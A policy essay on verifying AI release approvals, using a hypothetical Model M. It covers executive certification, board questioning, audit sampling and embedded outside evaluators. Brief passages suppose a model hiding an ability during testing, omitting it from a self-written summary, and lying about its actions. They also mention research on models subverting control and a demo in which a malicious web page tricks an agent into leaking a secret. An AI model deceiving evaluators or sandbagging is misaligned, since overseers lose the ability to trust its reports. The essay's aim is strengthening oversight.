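After the evidence closes, an outside examiner could write ten questions about it, each with four possible answers, and give them to the executive just before the executive signs. Someone guessing at random would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting at least eight right.

A person should choose the topics the questions cover and keep them secret until the test. Using a public random number to choose the files would prevent leaks, but if each cyberattack had its own file, ten random files would have only a 0.2% chance of including any of the four successful attacks.

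An executive who takes the test alone can search the bundle or ask an AI model for the answers. Supervision would prevent this, but staff could still coach the executive on likely topics. Coaching would teach the executive something, but it rewards memory more than judgement. An executive could remember that the model completed 4 of 20 attacks without understanding that another run might easily give 6.

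Questioning by a board committee tests understanding better because directors can ask follow-up questions. If the executive says the cyberattack result is acceptable, a director can ask why the limit is 5, what the four successful attacks had in common, and what would have changed the decision. The committee could bar the executive's staff from answering and keep a recording for examiners.

A friendly board can turn this into a formality by sending the questions in advance or letting a presentation fill the hour. Directors who have read only the same summary as the executive may not know what to ask, so the committee needs at least one independent specialist. Taking part in the decision also makes it awkward for the board to criticise it later. Involving the board in the decision would be a significant change at Anthropic, where the board normally hears about decisions after the executives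 have made them.

### A reviewer who argues against release

The developer could appoint a named person to write the strongest case against releasing Model M, and require the executive to answer it in writing. The approval would include the hashes of both documents. The executive would then have a short document focused on what might go wrong, unlike a 1,100-page report. OpenAI already plans something similar for its training runs.

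The easiest way to evade the measure is to appoint a reviewer who is too junior, too busy or too keen on the launch. That reviewer could raise three objections that the executive has already prepared answers to. Someone outside the launch team should choose the reviewer, and the reviewer's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the release date. The reviewer also needs access to the full bundle and several days to read it.

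Colleagues may discount the objections because objecting was the reviewer's job. They may also keep their own doubts to themselves, assuming the reviewer has raised them. The approval should therefore keep its separate field for anyone else's dissent.

### Legal penalties

Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally, among other things, that its financial reports contain no material misstatements. Section 906 adds prison terms of up to 10 years for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 years for doing so wilfully, according to DFIN (2026), a company that sells compliance software. A law for AI releases could similarly make Model M's executive certify what they had read and that they knew of no serious risk missing from it.

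Under such a law, an executive who signs without reading can still be charged over a false report. In *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., Cedric Kushner, James DiLorenzo, and Steven Angel*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a chief executive had certified an annual report containing forged auditors' reports without reading either the annual report or the certification. According to the complaint, as quoted in Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, he had relied on a director's word even though the auditors had warned him of misstatements that day. The SEC argued that he "knew, or was reckless in not knowing" that the accounts were false. He settled in 2005 without admitting guilt, paid $60,000 and accepted a permanent ban from running public companies.

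Such cases are rare. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions for false certification between 2020 and 2024, although it filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. The SEC has never brought a case solely over negligent certification, and it usually adds a certification charge to a fraud case against executives of a small company. Criminal cases can also fail, as when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, on all 36 counts.

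It is unclear whether certification improved financial reporting. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and found that reporting seemed to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the act applied to all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. The effect of certification is also hard to separate from the effects of the act's other parts and of rule changes that stock exchanges made around the same time.

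The evidence is stronger for another part of the act, Section 404, under which outside auditors check a company's internal controls. The smallest companies were exempt, and researchers found that companies just above the cut-off reported their earnings more cautiously than those just below it. This suggests that Model M's developer might gain more from an outside check of its procedures than from a more solemn signature.

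Studies of how investors reacted to certification are also inconclusive. One by Bruce Haslem and two colleagues found that certification didn't sway investors, because they already knew which companies were good or bad (reported by Florida State University, 2007). Coates and Srinivasan cite another study that found certification did matter to investors, and say the two studies used methods too different to reconcile.

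A Dutch law gives better evidence about personal promises. From 2016, professional accountants in the Netherlands had to take a one-time integrity oath, which added no legal penalties. Researchers compared companies whose finance chief had to take the oath with those whose finance chief did not. Reporting improved significantly where the finance chief took it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (2023). These companies used less aggressive accounting and were less likely to cut spending on things like maintenance just to meet an earnings target. The study covered only the first three years, so the effect may have faded since. Research on honesty oaths in business has had mixed results, according to IESE Business School.

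People who must certify something usually share the burden by collecting signatures from others. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) describes a survey of 102 companies, 92% of which had employees certify parts of the financial report for the executives. A quarter of the companies used 51 people or more. Many said concerns had rarely or never come up through the process, and about a third had no formal way to examine one.

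Model M's executive could likewise collect 50 signatures from engineers and rely on them without opening the report. Collecting signatures can serve a legitimate purpose, because engineers who must certify their own results may check them more carefully. But the executive's certificate should list what the executive personally read and whom they relied on for the rest. Harsh penalties could also deter good people from taking the job.

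### When AI does the reading

An executive can now ask an AI model to summarise the bundle, write the reasons and answer the written questions. Each measure would then produce a convincing record of work that the executive hadn't done.

Summaries are the most useful of these, and the riskiest. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026), evaluations of AI summaries of medical records now find that the most common failure is leaving out important information. This is particularly dangerous for a signer, who cannot tell from the summary alone that something is missing. *ReadingMachine* (2026) explains one cause. Many AI tools split large collections into passages and give the model only those that look relevant. Others summarise summaries, which loses information early. If Model M lied about its actions in one transcript out of thousands, that transcript might never reach the model writing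 the summary.

Readers of AI summaries may also understand less. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, cites a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood AI summaries less accurately than the original text. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it, and that AI summaries made polarised online discussions look balanced. An AI summary could similarly give an executive a false impression of how much the specialists disagree.

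None of this research concerned safety evaluations, and newer models may do better. People's summaries also leave things out, as the summary of the Iraq estimate did. A good AI summary might be better than one an employee rushed to write before a launch.

AI can also look for what a summary has missed. Lin and Welch built a detector that learned from doctors' old summaries which sentences in medical notes they considered important. It flags any such sentences missing from an AI summary. Across 5,000 hospital admissions, it took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Even at a thousand times that price, checking Model M's report would cost at most $130. But an AI developer has few old release reports for a detector to learn from, and the most dangerous finding may be a kind nobody has summarised before.

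Written reasons lose much of their value if AI writes them. A model could produce a persuasive page with six valid hashes in seconds, and the software would accept it. Liu's experiment on delegated reasons suggests that having AI write them could strengthen a bias towards release, though the experiment didn't involve AI. The developer could ask signers to declare any use of AI, but only 3% of the companies in EY's survey asked their certifiers a question like this. An executive questioned in person would find it harder to delegate the answers, provided that they have no earpiece or screen.

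Model M shouldn't summarise its own evaluations, and neither should a closely related model. If M had hidden an ability during testing, it could also leave signs of that ability out of the summary. It would be safer to have two models from different developers write summaries, include both in the bundle, and have the evaluator choose some original transcripts for the executive to read first. The executive could then use AI to search for more evidence, such as every transcript in which M lied about what it had done.

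### A workable set for Model M

Using every measure would take a lot of time and add little. For Model M, a reasonable set would be a 48-hour interval, signatures from the four specialists, separate signatures on up to five findings, written reasons, a reviewer who argues against release, and an hour of questioning by three directors. The developer could keep access logs without setting a target for reading time.

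If the evidence closed at 14:00 on Monday, the specialists would each read a quarter of the report by Tuesday evening. The reviewer, who had been following the tests as they finished, would complete the case against release at about the same time. The executive would read the summary, the worst findings and the objections, then write their reasons on Wednesday morning before facing the directors. They could sign just after 14:00, in time for an 18:00 launch. These are rough estimates of the work involved:

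| Task | Working hours |
|---|---|
| Four specialists read the report between them | 29 |
| Executive reads about 110 pages | 3 |
| Executive writes reasons and answers the reviewer | 1 |
| Reviewer prepares the case against release | 12 |
| Outside examiner prepares questions for the directors | 3 |
| Three directors prepare, one hour each | 3 |
| Executive, reviewer and directors meet for one hour | 5 |
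| **Total** | **56** |

The executive would spend only five of the 56 hours. At $500 an hour, the work would cost $28,000, which is trivial for a company that trains leading AI models. The two-day delay would be harder to accept, especially if a competitor was about to launch.

### Deterrence or ritual

Supporters can argue that these measures are worthwhile even if executives read no more than before. An executive who has signed next to the cyberattack result, waited 48 hours and answered questions about it cannot later plead ignorance. Since executives will be held responsible whether or not they read the evidence, they have a reason to demand honest summaries and to listen to staff who report problems. This argument holds only if punishment is a realistic prospect, and the SEC's record shows that harsh statutory penalties don't guarantee that.

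Critics can reply that more procedure leaves less room for judgement. In *Form over Substance?*, published the year Sarbanes-Oxley passed, Fairfax (2002) warned that certification might be only symbolic. *The certification effect of new legislation* (2023) found that the act may have protected chief executives. Companies subject to all its rules became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive when they had to correct their published earnings, while companies temporarily exempt from Section 404, a key rule, became 45% more likely to do so. Because the exemption did not cover certification, this is evidence about the effect of compliance generally. Model M's developer could likewise use its five signatures and board hearing to defend itself after a disaster.

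Experience in government doesn't clearly favour either side. In *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*, Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans note that the reported effects of systems for holding public organisations accountable are mixed.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different measures. A waiting period and separate signatures on the worst findings take little of the executive's time and remove two common excuses, so they seem worth having even if nobody reads more. The critics are probably right about reading-time targets, unsupervised quizzes and long chains of signatures, which people can satisfy without thinking about the model.

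Questioning by directors could make signers read the evidence, or it could become a formality. After ten releases, the developer could check whether the questioning had ever led anyone to repeat a test, add a condition or delay a launch. If it never had, the directors should ask harder questions or stop holding the meetings.

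## How an outside examiner checks an approval

Directors can question Model M's executive before the launch, but an outside examiner would more often arrive afterwards and work from records. Suppose criminals use Model M in a cyberattack, and an examiner arrives six months after the launch to investigate. The developer hands over the approval, the 16,384 files and the release gate's records.

### The examination

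1. Get the root hash from the outside log. The examiner looks up request 0412 there and finds c49d…17fa, without relying on the developer's own copy of the approval. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain that a log's operator can show different readers conflicting histories, or show an old version that lacks recent entries. The examiner can detect both by comparing the log's latest hash with the copies that outside witnesses hold.

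2. Recompute the hash from the files. The examiner should use their own computer and software, because a dishonest program could simply print the expected answer. If the files average a megabyte each, this takes a minute or so. The examiner then compares the manifest with the test plan to see whether all 12 evaluations are there.

3. Check the signatures and who held the keys. The approval needs valid signatures from the executive and the four specialists, and the root hash needs the evaluator's. The examiner should take the public keys from a list that the developer logged before the launch, since a forger could attach a new key to a forged approval. Travel and building-entry records can help show who had each signing device. If the executive was on a plane without internet at 14:11, someone else signed.

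4. Check the times. The public random numbers and outside timestamps should show that the evidence closed before the executive signed, and that the executive signed before 18:00.

5. Compare the approved model with the one in use. The examiner picks a live server and watches staff hash its weights, system prompt and safeguard settings. The examiner also tests the approval's conditions through an ordinary customer account, for example by giving the model a task that needs more than 50 actions and seeing whether it stops for human confirmation.

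6. Read a sample of the files, and grade the answers again using the evaluator's scoring rules.

7. Interview the signers separately, before they know what the examiner has found. Good questions are which result came closest to blocking the release, and why the executive didn't grant the cybersecurity lead two more days. People forget details in six months, so a vague answer is weak evidence. An answer that contradicts the executive's written reasons is stronger.

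Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. The first five steps mostly avoid this problem by testing narrow claims, such as whether certain files existed before a certain signature, but the last two require judgement.

### Eleven minutes for 1,100 pages

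The main warning sign in Model M's approval is that the executive signed it 11 minutes after the evidence closed. Reading all the evidence in that time would have required a pace of 100 pages a minute, 160 times normal reading speed. At normal speed, the executive could have read about seven pages.

The executive may have relied on a short summary and the specialists' advice, which the written reasons should make clear. The executive may instead have read drafts while the tests were running. An examiner could tell whether that is plausible from a draft access log that records the hash of each version the executive opened and how long it was open.

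Suppose the log shows that the executive had one draft open for 30 hours over the previous two weeks. Software can compare that draft with the final report. If five pages had changed, reading them would take about eight minutes, so the executive could have read everything. If 300 pages had changed because four evaluations were still running, the new pages alone would take eight hours to read.

Like any access log, this one can't prove that the executive was reading, and it is worth little unless the approval contains its hash.

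Comparing many releases makes the test more informative. If the executive took about 11 minutes each to approve a 200-page report and a 1,100-page report, they probably didn't spend that time reading.

### Other warning signs

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals contain the same root hash | The developer reused old evidence for a new release | The second approval covers the same configuration in another country |
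| Several overrides close together | Staff bypassed the gate to meet a deadline | One fault needed several fixes |
| A replacement bundle closed at 17:40 for an 18:00 launch | Someone removed a bad result | The evaluator found a bug |
| Five signatures within a few seconds | One person held all five keys | The signers were in the same room |
| The same written reasons in several approvals | The signer copied them without looking at the results | The releases were nearly identical |

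A repeated root hash is the easiest of these to interpret. Each honest bundle contains its own random completion value, so two honest bundles have different root hashes even when all their scores match. If a hash repeats, the examiner knows that the developer reused a bundle and only has to ask why.

The examiner can sort override records by date, requester and missing evidence. Six overrides spread over a year for unrelated faults look like emergencies, but six in the last week of a quarter, all without cybersecurity results, suggest that someone wanted to avoid the cybersecurity tests.

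If a replacement bundle arrives late, the examiner should compare it with the one it replaced. Suppose the evaluator regraded 40 transcripts. If the new grades are better for Model M in 20 and worse in the other 20, the correction was probably an ordinary bug fix. If they are better in 39, the examiner should regrade all 40 independently, although some genuine bugs do affect scores in only one direction. The examiner should also check how much time the signers had to review the new results.

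### How many files to read

Suppose 1% of the files are faulty, meaning that someone edited the transcript or the score doesn't fit the answer. Each file drawn at random has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* files are all sound is about 0.99^*n*. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. An examiner who draws about 300 files therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one.

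The number needed depends mainly on the share of faulty files. A bundle of a million files with 1% faulty would also require a sample of about 300. These are the figures for Model M's 16,384 files, allowing for the fact that the examiner doesn't draw the same file twice:

| Faulty files in the bundle | Files to draw for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,638 (10%) | 29 |
| 164 (1%) | 296 |
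| 16 (0.1%) | About 2,800 |
| 1 | 15,565 |

At three minutes a file, reading 300 files would take 15 hours. The figure of 300 assumes that the examiner recognises every faulty file they read. If they miss half of the faulty files, they would need to read about 600 files.

Random sampling is good at finding widespread carelessness, but a sample of 300 would have less than a 2% chance of including a single doctored transcript. The examiner should therefore also read the files most likely to matter, such as those from the four successful cyberattacks and the abandoned runs, and any that changed in a replacement bundle.

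The developer shouldn't choose the sample. The examiner can announce how many files they will draw, then use the next public random number to pick lines from the manifest. If the developer can't produce one of those files and has no record of deleting it for a good reason, the examiner should count the file as faulty.

If one file in a sample of 300 is faulty, the whole bundle could plausibly contain anywhere from one faulty file to roughly 250. The examiner should draw more files before deciding whether the fault was an isolated mistake.

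### Keeping the evidence confidential

The developer could print Model M's root hash in a press release without revealing the test results. But even after the launch, the developer should show the completion value only to people who may inspect the whole bundle, because outsiders who had it could guess simple results and check whether the hash matches.

The developer can disclose a single transcript by publishing it with a membership proof, the 14 neighbouring hashes that connect the transcript to the root hash. A court could confirm from these that the transcript was part of the evidence the executive approved. The proof also reveals the file's name, size and position in the manifest, and the approximate number of files in the bundle. File names should therefore be neutral.

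A membership proof is not evidence that the file is typical. The developer could publish ten reassuring transcripts, each with a valid proof, and keep the alarming ones private. Readers would learn more if the ten were chosen using a public random number.

Some evidence, such as detailed answers about biological weapons, may be too sensitive even for an examiner to read. The examiner might still be able to check it inside a trusted execution environment, using an approach adapted from Shiina and colleagues' system. Before any information derived from a user's data leaves the protected hardware, that system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident log.

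In a demonstration with invented data, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into leaking a user's secret. A second agent investigated inside the protected hardware and reported the cause without repeating the secret. The logging made the system about 0.5% slower on a benchmark of agent tasks.

For Model M, an AI examiner could read all 16,384 files inside such a system and send out only its findings. The developer could inspect the log to confirm nothing else had left. The human examiner would have to trust the hardware's makers and the AI's reading.

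When METR publicly reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Publishing a root hash of everything METR saw would also have let METR or a court check that the files were the same if a court ordered Anthropic to produce them in 2030.

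### Who could examine an approval now

Several outside groups already work inside AI companies or soon will. No developer is known to use evidence-bound approvals, so for now these groups would have to check ordinary emails, meeting minutes and sign-off records against the dates of the test results.

METR probably has the best access. Six of its staff work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions.

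METR has also used most of the methods an examiner would need. For a pilot review in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of the August 2026 Risk Report, it received a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. It agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

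In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that this makes METR an effective check. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that embedded evaluators should verify whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments. That role would naturally include checking release approvals. But SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

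These ties matter less for the first five steps of the examination, because a second examiner with the same records could repeat most of those steps and catch a mistake. They matter more in interviews, where a friendly examiner might accept a weak answer. The lack of a secure right of access matters at every stage.

OpenAI's four assessors have narrower access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four has the job of examining release approvals:

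- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is studying OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
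- Goodfire is studying models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce could come closest to examining an approval. For six weeks from early December, its staff can review selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They could sample transcripts straight away but would probably have to request approval records. OpenAI decides whether to grant such requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't report publicly on an approval for internal use, but it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

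Apollo's terms would make the interviews harder to use. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI executive told Apollo that they had signed without opening the report, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence, such as an access log, showed it. A good access log would therefore make an examiner less dependent on the company's consent. If OpenAI declined to confirm the executive's account, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

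The next group of examiners may have broader jobs. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The pledges also don't mention approval records.

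The auditors' contracts could fill that gap by giving them access to every release approval, the evidence behind it and the record of overrides. The contracts should also let the auditors tell the board, and preferably the public, if the company refuses that access. The six companies have promised minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and those standards could require each approval to contain a hash of the evidence it cites. An auditor could then start with the first releases of 2027, without reconstructing old decisions from emails.

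### Legal powers and penalties

All these examiners depend on the developer's permission. Public authorities have firmer powers, though they differ greatly between California and the European Union.

California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. As passed in 2025, the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It doesn't give the office a routine right to inspect release approvals, so the state would probably see one only in an investigation or lawsuit.

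SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

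Suppose Model M's developer had a framework requiring the executive to read the full report, and announced that the executive had done so. The outside timestamps and an empty draft log would be strong evidence that the announcement was false. If the developer had announced only that the executive "considered the evaluation results", the same records would be much weaker evidence of a false statement. The penalty is also small for a company that trains leading AI models.

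The European Union's powers go further. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. These would probably include a release approval and the evidence bundle. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

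Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing such a request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could demand Model M's approval if the developer sold the model in the EU, but it couldn't demand a hash or an access log that the developer had never created.
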